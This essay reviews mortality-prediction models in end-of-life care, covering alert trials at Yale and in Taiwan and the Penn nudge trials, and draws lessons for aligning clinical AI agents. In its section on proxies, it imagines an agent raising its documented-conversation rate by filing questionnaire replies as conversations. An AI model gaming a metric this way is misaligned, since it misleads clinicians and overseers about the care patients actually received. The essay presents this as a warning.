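# Lessons from mortality-prediction algorithms for aligning clinical decision agents

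## How a predicted risk of death becomes a decision about care

A mortality prediction model is an algorithm that estimates a patient's chance of dying within a set period, most often six months or a year. Since the late 2010s, hospitals and cancer practices, many in the United States, have used these models to choose which patients to ask about their end-of-life wishes or refer for palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and distress and help patients make choices during serious illness. Researchers have tested several of these models in working clinics, so there is evidence about what happened after the models made their predictions.

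That evidence is relevant to clinical agents, AI systems that pursue a medical goal over several steps and can act as well as give advice. Aligning such an agent means getting it to pursue what patients and clinicians want. Near the end of life, what they want is hard to measure, and some mistakes can't be undone.

The evidence comes from a small part of a large literature. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies and found that 51 mainly predicted death or survival. Only 21 of the 121 had reached prospective use or a clinical workflow. Another 80 had only tested a model on data from the place where it was built.

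### Why hospitals wanted a score

A serious illness conversation is a structured talk between clinician and patient about prognosis, goals and treatment wishes. Many patients die with no record of one. Among 311 patients with blood cancers in *Serious illness conversations and quality of end-of-life care*, a 2025 study of people who had died, 63 (20%) had a conversation on record. Some conversations may have gone unrecorded, but few clinicians dispute that many patients die without one. Hospital staff have little time for these conversations and difficulty knowing which patients to have them with. *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (2023) gives these two obstacles among its main reasons for using a mortality score.

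The usual objection to having doctors pick the patients themselves is that they overestimate survival. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) covered 42 studies. When clinicians estimated survival as a length of time, they overestimated it in thirteen comparisons and underestimated it in five. Pooling the figures gave a median prediction of about 44 days against an actual 25, but White and colleagues warned that the studies differed too much for the pooled number to be very reliable.

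The bias does not appear everywhere. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer* (2022), eight oncologists underestimated survival for 43.5% of 200 patients and overestimated it for 23%. Eight doctors is a small sample, but their patients probably resemble those at a cancer clinic more than the patients in White's review do. It is safer to say that clinicians' estimates are unreliable in both directions and tend to be optimistic for patients already in palliative care.

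### From the health record to the conversation

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman with metastatic cancer has a clinic appointment on Thursday. Her clinic uses the system that Parikh, Manz and colleagues developed at the University of Pennsylvania and described in *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (2019).

The software uses her age and sex, counts of her past diagnosis codes, and laboratory results from the previous 180 days, all from her health record. Her latest level of albumin, a blood protein that tends to fall in serious illness, strongly influences the prediction. None of the inputs describe her hopes or fears. Parikh and colleagues had trained the models on past patients to predict death within 180 days of a clinic visit, using dates of death from the hospital's own records and a federal death file.

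If her score is 22%, the system flags her for action only if the threshold is set below that. In a 2018 pilot at one practice, the Pennsylvania team set the threshold at 30%, after consulting the clinicians involved and looking at an earlier hospital tool, so she would not have been flagged. She would have been flagged in the later trial, where the threshold was 10%. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 weeks of follow-up from that trial.

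Once the system has flagged a patient, her oncologist sees her name on a weekly list and, by default, gets a text message on Thursday morning unless the oncologist has opted out. The oncologist can still decide that this is the wrong day to talk, and the patient can say that she would rather not. If they do talk, the oncologist writes a particular type of note in the record, and researchers later count these notes. The patient might then stop chemotherapy sooner, ask for help with pain, or carry on as before because her current plan already suits her.

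At BJC HealthCare, a system based in St. Louis, staff members personally passed mortality-risk alerts to doctors. Saleska, Moore and colleagues (2025) reported on the program's first four years in *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*. When a patient had no earlier talk on record, 54% of the physicians who responded chose to start one and 24% asked the palliative care team to do it. Recorded talks rose from 1.2% of hospital encounters in 2021 to 6.7% in 2024. BJC had also trained more than 300 clinicians and enlarged its palliative care capacity, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the score.

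The conversation may lead to palliative care or to hospice. Palliative care addresses physical, psychological, social and spiritual needs, and patients can receive it alongside treatment for their disease, starting years before death. Hospice is for people near death who have usually stopped treatment aimed at the disease. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, covers hospice for patients whom doctors expect to live six months or less. A predicted risk of death within six months is therefore a fairly good guide to hospice eligibility, but only a rough guide to who needs palliative care, since someone can be in severe pain with years to live.

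### Measuring how good the flags are

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will die within 180 days. It gives 50 patients a risk of 60%, 200 patients a risk of 20%, and the remaining 750 a risk of 4%. Thirty patients die in the top group, 40 in the middle group and 30 in the bottom group.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. It is perfect in this example, because exactly 40 of the 200 people with a predicted risk of 20% die. Sensitivity is the share of deaths that occur among flagged people. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who die. Both depend on the threshold the clinic sets.

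| Threshold | Patients flagged | Deaths among them | Deaths missed | False flags | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 30% | 60% |
| 10% | 250 | 70 | 30 | 180 | 70% | 28% |
| 3% | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 100% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% identifies 40 more people who will die but adds 160 false flags, four for each extra death found. No statistic can settle whether that is worthwhile. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be set by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a needless intervention. On their account, a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine false flags for each true one. Clinicians in different countries, discussing a model that guides surgery for ovarian tumors,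 arrived at thresholds from 5% to 40%. A low threshold is defensible if a flag only prompts a conversation, since a false flag then takes some time and perhaps causes some distress. But nine false flags for each true one would be intolerable if a flag led a hospital to withhold treatment.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model gives a random patient who dies a higher score than a random patient who survives. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient who dies and one who survives. The model gives the patient who dies the higher score in 55,200 pairs and gives both patients the same score in 28,600. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 69,500 / 90,000, or about 0.77.

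The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated model can still have a high AUC. Halving every score would leave the AUC at 0.77, but a 50% threshold would then flag nobody. The Pennsylvania models show a milder version of the problem. Parikh and colleagues compared three models, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.88, and set each model's threshold to flag the riskiest 2% of patients. That threshold was 15% for one model and 33% for another.

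Overall accuracy, the share of patients whom a model classifies correctly, is a poor guide when death is uncommon. All three models scored 95% or higher, but a model that flagged nobody would have scored 96%, because only 4% of the patients died. Of the patients the best model flagged, about half died within 180 days. These deaths made up only about a quarter of all deaths, a share calculated from the published rates.

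The balance was different at the trial's 10% threshold, where the system flagged 2,261 of 20,506 patients. Of the 1,417 patients who had died by the end of follow-up, the system had flagged 795, a sensitivity of 56%. Its positive predictive value was 35%.

Doctors face the same trade-off when they predict without software. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (2022), a study of patients with advanced cancer, 77% of the patients whom doctors expected to die within a week did, but the doctors predicted only 37% of the deaths that occurred in that time.

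A clinic that buys a model cannot assume that anyone has checked these figures on patients like its own. Medical centers were already using the End of Life Care Index, a one-year mortality score from the health-records company Epic, when Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025) tested it in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*. They knew of no earlier independent validation.

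### What a risk of death leaves out

Even if it is perfectly calibrated, the invented patient's 22% only means that about 22 in 100 past patients with records like hers died within 180 days, given the care doctors were then providing. It does not estimate what would happen if she stopped chemotherapy or tried a different drug. Two patients can have the same score even though one has an infection that the right antibiotic would cure and the other has a condition that no treatment would help. To decide what to do for either patient, someone has to compare the likely results of each option and judge which is better for that patient.

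Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can keep strong discrimination or calibration after deployment and still make patients worse off, sometimes because its prediction helps cause the outcome. They argue that evaluators should examine how a model affects treatment decisions and patients.

The score also doesn't measure what a patient wants. *Classification of Documented Goals of Care Among Hospitalized Patients* covers 109 patients at high predicted risk of death. Its 2025 follow-up, *Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes*, puts that risk at 50% or more within six months. In the 338 recorded discussions, the most common goal was to maintain or improve function (33%), followed by living longer. A system that assumed high-risk patients preferred comfort would have been wrong about many of them.

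The score also does not closely track which patients are ready for a conversation. In the 2018 Pennsylvania pilot, clinicians reviewed 171 flagged patients and judged 100 of them suitable for a conversation in the coming week. The average predicted risk was 67% among the patients they chose and 64% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Advisers, agents and the weight on the proxy

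Death within 180 days is the model's label, the machine-learning term for the recorded outcome that its developers trained it to predict. The clinic wants to know how much a patient would gain from a conversation or from palliative care, and it uses the predicted risk as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for that benefit. Developers had an obvious reason to choose death, since a government file records its date. A patient's goals are much harder to turn into data. For example, the two readers who classified those 338 discussions agreed only 75% of the time.

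The Pennsylvania model produces a number, and a clinician decides what to do about it. An agent has an objective, which is a goal or score that its developers train it or tell it to pursue. It can act toward that objective by ordering a test, booking a referral or writing to the patient, then check the result and try something else. The boundary between the two isn't sharp, because an opt-out reminder goes ahead unless somebody stops it, and a referral that software places by default is even closer to what an agent does.

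A weak proxy does limited harm when a clinician decides whether to act on the score. At BJC, about a fifth of the physicians who responded neither started a conversation nor asked the palliative care team to start one. If the alert had booked the appointment automatically, their patients would have received one anyway.

Doctors who check the model's list can strike names off, but the list doesn't help them with patients the model left out, who accounted for 622 of the 1,417 deaths in the Pennsylvania trial. The score was also meant to correct doctors' optimism, and that same optimism may lead them to strike off some patients who badly needed the talk. There is a real case for letting the software act on its own when the action is as mild as a reminder.

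That case weakens as the actions become more serious and the system gets more freedom to choose its means. A prediction model with a poor label sends the wrong names to the clinic, but an agent with a poor objective can find new ways to score well on it. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to raise the share of high-risk patients who have a documented conversation. The agent could schedule unhurried talks. It could also send every such patient a short questionnaire and file the replies under the note type that counts as a conversation, which would raise the measured rate faster without helping anyone understand the patients better. Hospital staff also game their targets, but a colleague often notices, and each human step the hospital removes leaves one fewer person who could notice.

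## Showing doctors a risk score: alert trials at Yale and in Taiwan

The simplest way to use a mortality prediction model is to show doctors its risk score without recommending any action. Researchers have tested this several times, and it has mostly changed very little. The rationale is that doctors misjudge survival, so better estimates should lead to better decisions.

An early large test was SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, which ran at five American academic hospitals. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) describes the model used to estimate seriously ill inpatients' chances of surviving for 180 days. The SUPPORT team gave doctors survival estimates and created more opportunities for them to talk with patients. Connors and colleagues (1995) reported in *A controlled trial to improve care for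 seriously ill hospitalized patients* that neither care nor outcomes improved. Use of hospital resources hardly differed between the groups (adjusted ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.12). Connors and colleagues concluded that more communication might not be enough to change established practice, and that "more proactive and forceful measures" might be needed.

In 1995, few hospitals could show doctors a risk estimate on the screen where they ordered treatment. Yale's hospitals could by 2019, so it was reasonable to try giving doctors estimates again.

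### The Yale heart failure trial

Ahmad, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure*, reported REVEAL-HF, a randomized trial. Between November 2019 and March 2021, they enrolled 3,124 adults in the Yale New Haven Health System. All had raised NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, and had received intravenous diuretics, which clear excess fluid, soon after admission. The researchers randomly assigned 1,590 patients to the alert group and 1,534 to usual care.

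For each patient in the alert group, software used age, weight, blood pressure and a set of laboratory results to calculate the risk of dying within a year. The estimate appeared while a clinician was entering orders, above a color-coded bar running from very low to very high risk. The clinician could mark it as appropriate, too high or too low, or choose "not sure", and then continue as before. According to AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022), the median was nine alerts per patient and five per clinician.

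The alert may have included more than the risk score. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Risk EValuation And Its Impact on ClinicAL Decision Making and Outcomes*, describes a plan to include links to treatment guidelines. Even with a link, the clinician still has to work out whether and how this patient's risk should change the patient's care.

The primary outcome combined readmission to hospital within 30 days and death from any cause within a year. It occurred in 619 patients with the alert (38.9%) and 603 without it (39.3%), a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.89). Doctors prescribed the same heart failure drugs at discharge in both groups and implanted defibrillators at similar rates.

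Doctors in the two groups also made similar numbers of palliative care referrals. Referrals rose with predicted risk in both groups, although doctors in the usual-care group never saw the prediction, so doctors seem to have recognized many of the sickest patients without it. According to The Hospitalist's report from the conference where Ahmad presented the results, doctors referred 23.4% of usual-care patients and 15.6% of alert patients in the high-risk band. In the very-high-risk band, the rates were 50% and 40%. These groups were small and the differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the alert prompted referrals.

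Patients with a higher predicted risk tended to be less likely to receive the recommended heart failure drugs, according to Healio's *REVEAL-HF* (2022), and this was equally true in both groups. Doctors can have good reasons to withhold a drug, such as failing kidneys or low blood pressure, but if some patients missed out through neglect, the alert did not correct it.

### Were the Yale predictions any good?

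The model's AUC was 0.74, so it ranked patients moderately well, but its calibration looks worse. The published share of patients in each risk band gives the highest average risk the model could have predicted, if every patient is assumed to be at the top of their band.

| Risk band | Predicted one-year risk | Share of patients | Most the band could add to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Under 5% | 25.1% | 1.3 points |
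| Low | 5–15% | 48.7% | 7.3 points |
| Medium | 15–30% | 20.0% | 6.0 points |
| High or very high | Over 30% | 6.2% | 6.2 points |
| All patients | | 100% | 20.8 points |

Even on these generous assumptions, the average predicted risk was no more than about 21%, and a realistic figure is nearer 14%. Yet 27.1% of the alert group and 26.1% of the usual-care group died within a year, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Provision of 1-year mortality data for patients hospitalized with heart failure*. That summary mislabels the trial's primary outcome, so its numbers should be treated with some caution, but a reporting error is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The risk estimates shown to doctors were probably too low.

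Some doctors may have noticed. Clinicians called the estimate too low in 5.3% of their responses and too high in 1.7%. In 63.6%, they were "not sure".

REVEAL-HF tested a mediocre score, so its failure does not prove that a good one would fail too. An experiment with a prediction that was correct by design comes closer to testing that.

### Better estimates, same recommendations

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) showed oncologists three written cases of advanced lung cancer, with good, intermediate and poor prognoses. For each case, the oncologists estimated life expectancy and decided whether to recommend advance care planning (a discussion of the patient's wishes for future care) and whether to refer the patient to palliative care. They then saw the same case with one added sentence giving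 an imaginary algorithm's prediction, and answered again. Fifty-one oncologists completed all the questions.

Parikh and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate if it fell within 33% of a benchmark, which they took from an established lung cancer index and adjusted after talking to specialists. Before the oncologists saw the prediction, 54.9% of their estimates were accurate. Afterwards 75.8% were, a gain of 20.9 percentage points. The wording made a large difference:

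- A range in months, such as "18 to 24 months", raised accuracy by 27.4 points.
- A comparison with the doctor's other patients, such as "a poor prognosis", raised it by only 2.0 points, which could be chance.
- Both together raised it by 33.4 points.

The gain is less impressive because the range in months was centered on the benchmark, so an oncologist who simply copied the range would have scored as accurate. The doctors did absorb the information, but their recommendations hardly changed. Across 153 pairs of answers, the advance care planning recommendation changed in two (1.3%) and the palliative care recommendation in one (0.7%).

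There was little room for change, though. In the poor-prognosis case, 98% of the oncologists had already recommended advance care planning and 94% had recommended palliative care. In the good-prognosis case, only 43% had recommended palliative care, but a prediction that the patient would live for about three years gives little reason to refer her sooner. (Guidelines support referral for all three patients, whatever their prognosis.) So the intermediate case was the only one where a better estimate might have changed many doctors' recommendations. The oncologists were also answering the same question twice within minutes, and people like to be consistent. They probably also recommend more in a survey, when no patients are waiting, than they do in practice, as Parikh and colleagues acknowledge.

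A small pilot in Indiana looks more encouraging at first. In *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, Mahendraker, Gutierrez-Asis and colleagues (2024) studied patients transferred to an academic hospital from other facilities. When a model put a patient's risk of dying in hospital within 30 days above a threshold, the researchers messaged the doctor in charge on the second day of the stay. Doctors planned a goals-of-care discussion or a palliative consultation for 9 of 42 patients, compared with 4 of 42 in a group from the month before the pilot. Seven of the planned discussions took place within 72 hours in the pilot group, compared with two in the earlier group.

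The pilot is weak evidence. Nobody randomized the patients, and the two groups differed in body weight, employment and where they had come from. Mahendraker and colleagues report a P value below 0.001 for nine against four, but an ordinary chi-square test on those counts gives about 0.13. Besides the score, the message included a question about whether the doctor planned to hold a discussion or call in palliative care, and that question may have had more effect than the score did.

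In Indiana, the doctors agreed with the model that all 42 patients were at risk of dying, but planned a discussion for only nine of them. They rated 17 as being at mild risk, which partly explains why they planned so few. Even so, a doctor can fully accept a prediction and still see no reason to act on it that week.

### An alert that led to intensive care

In Taiwan, a mortality prediction did change what happened to patients. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients in emergency departments or on hospital wards. A neural network read each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimated the patient's risk of dying.

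The software sent a smartphone alert to the responsible doctor when a patient's score was above the 95th percentile of a reference population. Hospital patients are sicker than that population, so about 10% of them exceeded the threshold. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, the message reported that the ECG indicated a high risk of death, then added, "Please intensively attend to patient's conditions." It included a link to the ECG and the prediction. Doctors could also look up the scores of low-risk patients, but received no message about them. Patients in the control group had usual care.

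Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. That is about one fewer death for every 140 patients whose ECG the system read. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99.

Nearly all the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, as expected if the alerts caused it. Their hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90), and they received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*, put the absolute difference in this group at 7 deaths per 100 patients. Deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which accounts for only about two of those seven. Most of the deaths prevented were therefore from other causes, even though the prediction came from a heart test. This fits the idea that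 the alerts worked as a general prompt to check on the patient. Lin and colleagues say they have not established exactly how the alerts reduced deaths.

An AI reading of an ECG does not have this effect by itself. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) reported a hospital trial of software that checked ECGs for signs of a weakly pumping heart. Doctors ordered an echocardiogram, the ultrasound scan that would confirm the finding, for 17.1% of patients in the intervention group and 17.3% of controls. Death rates at 30 days were also similar, at 4.3% and 4.5%.

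The Taiwanese result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. The confidence interval for the main outcome barely excludes no effect, and the trial took place in two hospitals. Several of the researchers could profit from sales of the algorithm outside Taiwan's military hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, covered no other randomized trial that showed a reduction in deaths as its primary outcome.

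In *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system*, Hsieh, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the extra care in the alert group meant higher spending on drugs and intensive care. The average total cost was $6,204 per patient, compared with $5,803 for controls. The estimated cost per death averted was $59,500, but the interval around that estimate ran from a small saving to a cost of $385,950.

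A count of deaths at 90 days also leaves out whether patients wanted the care they received, which matters a good deal near the end of life. A patient who is alive on day 90 is a success in this trial even if she would have refused intensive care had anyone asked. This measure is fair for most people who arrive at an emergency department, but it may not be for a patient with advanced cancer.

### Why the scores changed so little

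The Yale trial's null result is probably due in part to doctors ignoring the alerts, though nobody knows how many did. Harriette Van Spall, a cardiologist at McMaster University who discussed the trial at the conference, said that many clinicians find such alerts more annoying than informative, The Hospitalist reported. Inattention can't explain the lung cancer experiment, where the oncologists read the prediction, revised their estimates and still recommended the same care.

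Low statistical power is a weaker explanation. Ahmad and colleagues accept that they could have missed a benefit confined to some subgroup. For the whole trial, a rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% interval for the primary outcome from 3.8 percentage points better with the alert to 3.0 points worse, so a small benefit is possible. But the results rule out a relative reduction in deaths as large as Taiwan's. A 17% cut in one-year deaths at Yale would have been a fall of about 4.4 points, and a similar calculation for deaths alone excludes a fall of more than about 2 points.

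The idea that doctors already had the information has more support. Palliative referrals at Yale tracked the risk score even though doctors received no alert for half the patients, and the Indiana doctors agreed with every flag. Van Spall pointed out that nearly three-quarters of the Yale patients were at low or very low predicted risk. Alerts appeared for these patients too, so most alerts showed that the patient would probably be fine. In Taiwan, doctors received a message only when the predicted risk was high, which must have made it easier to take seriously. The message may also have given them new information, because few doctors can see a risk of death in an ECG that shows no obvious abnormality.

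The Yale doctors also had little they could do in response to the score. Most of their patients had a form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat, and Van Spall said that no treatment for it would change because of a risk score. Ahmad similarly told Healio that clinicians "do not know what to do with this information" unless recommendations come with it. In Taiwan, by contrast, a doctor who received a warning could examine the patient, order tests and call the intensive care unit within the hour.

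This last explanation seems the most important, but naming an action doesn't guarantee that an alert will work. A later heart failure trial used alerts tailored to each patient's recommended drugs, and prescribing at discharge did not improve. AJMC's *Tailored EHR Alerts Fail to Improve Acute HF Medication Prescription at Discharge* lists several likely reasons, including the number of alerts and hospital doctors' belief that long-term drugs were the outpatient clinic's job. SUPPORT had likewise offered more than a number. The alert has to name an action that the person receiving it considers their own job and can take immediately.

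None of these trials compared the same score with and without an action attached, and Yale and Taiwan differed in their patients, their models and how often the alerts fired. The claim that the attached action made the difference is therefore an inference across studies. It still explains the results much better than the quality of the predictions does. The oncologists had a prediction that was correct by design, and it changed almost nothing, while an estimate from a single ECG was enough in Taiwan, where it triggered a response that could save lives.

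The same prediction can also lead to opposite responses. Yale's researchers hoped that a high risk of death would prompt better drug treatment, and they counted palliative referrals too. In Taiwan, it led to intensive care, and when an alert prevents a death this way, its prediction turns out wrong. Using the same model, an agent meant to prevent deaths would push a high-risk patient toward intensive care, while an agent meant to raise palliative referrals might push her away from it.

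Researchers in the United States have since added an explicit recommendation to a heart failure score. TrialX's *Promoting Palliative Care for People With Heart Failure* describes a randomized trial, now recruiting, in which hospital clinicians see a validated one-year mortality estimate with advice encouraging timely referral to palliative care. Cancer doctors at the University of Pennsylvania had already been getting reminders to talk with a particular patient that week.

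## Prompting cancer doctors to talk: the University of Pennsylvania trial

By 2019, cancer doctors at the University of Pennsylvania had trained in serious illness conversations. For about a year, each had also received a weekly email comparing the number of conversations they had recorded with anonymous figures for colleagues. Yet the doctors still recorded a conversation at less than 4% of visits by patients whom the mortality model would have flagged. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested whether the model could raise that figure if each flag came with a request to talk to a particular patient on a particular day.

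### From the score to the text message

The system ran on a weekly cycle.

1. On Thursday morning, the software calculated a 180-day risk of death for every patient with an appointment the following week.
2. For each clinician, it listed up to six patients with the highest risks, leaving out anyone below 10%.
3. The clinician received an email giving his or her number of conversations over the past four weeks and a comparison with colleagues. A link led to the list, which described the patients as people "who may benefit from an SIC" (a serious illness conversation). Beside each name was a box for declining the reminder.
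4. On the morning of the visit, the clinician received a text message suggesting a conversation, unless he or she had ticked the box or the patient had had a recorded conversation in the previous two months.

The published description of the list mentions patients' identifiers and any earlier conversations, but no risk figure. If doctors saw none, the system was close to the reverse of the Yale alert, which gave doctors a number but didn't ask them to do anything. The system also asked for something that was clearly the oncologist's job, talking to a patient at that day's appointment, and so met the condition that the Yale and Taiwan results point to.

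Doctors and patients could both refuse the conversation. But the university's review board had waived informed consent because it judged the risks to be minimal, so nobody had to ask patients whether they wanted software to estimate their risk of death.

### Switching the clinics over in pairs

The trial covered 78 clinicians, 42 of them oncologists, at nine clinics. Manz and colleagues combined the two smallest clinics to make eight groups. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group began with usual care and moved to the new system at a different time, in a randomly assigned order.

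| Clinic groups | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | Usual care | Prompts | Prompts | Prompts | Prompts |
| Second pair | Usual care | Usual care | Prompts | Prompts | Prompts |
| Third pair | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Prompts | Prompts |
| Fourth pair | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Prompts |

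From week 5 to week 16, the researchers could compare clinics that had the prompts with clinics still waiting for them. They could also compare each clinic with its own earlier record. The model ran in the waiting clinics without sending prompts, so the researchers knew which patients it would have flagged there.

The design suits a hospital that wants every clinic to have the new system eventually. But the prompts always come later than usual care, so a change that was happening anyway can look like an effect of the prompts. The mix of patients also shifted, with gastrointestinal cancer clinics supplying 5% of the visits under usual care and 20% of the visits with prompts, while myeloma clinics went from 21% to 5%. Manz and colleagues adjusted for clinic and calendar period, which deals with both problems if the statistical model is right. Every clinic had the prompts from week 17 onward,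 so the 40-week results depend much more heavily on that adjustment.

### More conversations, with flagged and unflagged patients

The first report covered 14,607 patients. Clinicians recorded conversations at 3.6% of high-risk visits under usual care and 15.2% with the prompts. Across all visits, the rate rose from 1.3% to 4.6%. The increase lasted in the 40-week results, in which Manz and colleagues reported rates at high-risk visits of 3.4% under usual care and 13.5% with the prompts.

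Penn's publicity describes this as a fourfold increase, which is correct for the raw rates, but the adjusted effect is smaller. In the raw 40-week figures, the odds of a conversation at a high-risk visit (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 4.5 times as high with the prompts. After adjustment, they were 2.6 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 3.7. Some of the raw increase therefore probably came from the mix of clinics or from a trend already under way. The adjusted effect is still large by the standards of the alert trials.

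Conversations also became more common with patients the model had not flagged, rising from 0.9% of visits to 3.0%. Because there were so many of these visits, they accounted for 752 of the 1,262 conversations (60%) recorded with the prompts in place. Manz and colleagues suggested in 2020 that doctors had become used to thinking about mortality risk. The weekly email may also have contributed, because it counted conversations with every patient, so talking with an unflagged patient improved a doctor's figures just as much. Some of these patients may also have been over the 10% threshold but ranked too low to make a busy doctor's list of six.

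The model seems to have helped only modestly in choosing which patients had conversations. Under usual care, doctors couldn't see which patients the model had flagged, but they were already 3.6 times as likely to record a conversation at a flagged patient's visit as at other visits. With the prompts, they were 4.5 times as likely. The prompts greatly increased the number of conversations but improved the targeting only somewhat, which fits the evidence from Yale that doctors recognize many of their sickest patients unaided.

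In Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations*, Ravi Parikh, one of the trial's leaders, said that a small number of physicians who "really bought into the intervention" had mainly driven the increase in conversations. All the clinicians improved, but most did not change much, and some doubted that the model had flagged the right people. A flagged patient's chance of a conversation still depended a good deal on which doctor she had. The result is also harder to extend to other hospitals, since a clinic without a few enthusiasts might see little change.

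### Most flagged patients were not expected to die

The trial reports call the flagged patients "high-risk", which is easy to misread because the model gave a typical flagged patient about a two-in-three chance of being alive six months later. The median predicted risk of death within 180 days was 34% under usual care and 36% with the prompts, and the middle half of predictions ran from 20% to about 55%. These medians are close to the positive predictive value of 35% at the end of follow-up.

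A stricter threshold would still have flagged many patients who lived longer than 180 days. In an earlier test of the model, a 40% threshold flagged only 2.5% of patients, and 45% of those died within 180 days, Physician's Weekly reported.

The low threshold is suitable for prompting doctors to talk with patients, but it makes the label risky to pass on. An agent that received the label "high-risk" without the threshold could easily assume that every patient in the group is dying, and it would be wrong about most of them.

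Any version of the list would miss some patients. *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* applied the Pennsylvania model to 3,280 patients who had died, and for some of them the predicted risk rose only close to death. The paper suggests that such patients may not benefit from prognostic algorithms at all. By the time the software flags them, they may have no clinic visit left for the conversation.

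### Which part of the package worked

The trial tested the risk model, the lists, the new emails and the text messages together, so it cannot separate their effects. Manz and colleagues guessed that the most powerful part was the default, under which doctors received text reminders unless they declined them. Data from the year before the trial give this some support, because doctors were already getting weekly comparisons with their peers and recorded few conversations.

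A second Pennsylvania trial, reported in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), provides better evidence. Between September 2021 and March 2022, it enrolled 4,450 patients with a predicted risk of at least 10%. Text reminders had become routine by then, so every patient's doctor received them, including in the control group. The researchers randomized whether clinician teams got weekly peer comparisons. Separately, they randomized whether patients got a message before their visit containing a three-question survey to prepare them for a conversation.

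| Group | Patients with a recorded conversation within six months |
|---|---|
| Text reminders to doctors only | 11.2% |
| Reminders plus peer comparison | 11.5% |
| Reminders plus patient survey | 11.5% |
| Reminders plus both | 14.1% |

Neither peer comparison nor the survey added anything by itself. The two together may have helped, but the evidence only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.049). So naming the patient and sending the reminder probably produced most of the original increase.

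Neither trial tested the reminders without the model. A hospital might get a similar rise in conversations by texting doctors about every patient with metastatic cancer, or by letting a nurse choose the patients. The trials show that a package containing a mortality model works, but without that comparison we don't know how much the predictions add.

The second trial's rates are also rather low. They cover six months of care for each patient, yet they are below the first trial's rate of 15.2% of single visits. Its patients were less ill, with a median predicted risk of 18% to 19%, which probably explains part of the gap. The reminders may also have become less effective once they were routine, but the trials were too different to tell.

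### Counting notes instead of conversations

Both trials counted a conversation when a clinician filed a note containing a particular template. The published plan for the second trial, *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* (Takvorian, Bekelman and colleagues, 2021), describes this as a proxy for completed conversations. It adds that the note is also valuable in itself because it lets other staff see what the patient wants. That is a fair point, since an emergency doctor can't use a conversation that nobody wrote down.

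The count can still rise without doctors talking more. The 2020 figures suggest that doctors did not simply switch to the template from other kinds of notes, because at high-risk visits, advance care planning notes without the template were about as common with the prompts (2.3%) as under usual care (2.2%). But doctors may have begun to record talks that they previously left undocumented. Parikh told Relias Media that some physicians had not been documenting their discussions, so some of the measured increase is probably better record-keeping.

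The trial's main outcome was the number of conversations on record. The weekly email used the same number to judge doctors, which makes the measure more vulnerable to gaming. A hurried doctor could raise the number with a two-minute exchange and a completed template. Nothing in the trial reports suggests that this was common, and the doctors had little to gain beyond a better number in an email.

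Neither trial measured the quality of the conversations. Manz and colleagues did not ask patients about their mood, distress or quality of life, and Takvorian and colleagues acknowledge that a note is not a robust measure of a conversation's quality. An earlier randomized trial of the same conversation guide found less anxiety and depression among patients, which is some reason for optimism. It did not show that care matched patients' wishes more closely, which is itself hard to measure.

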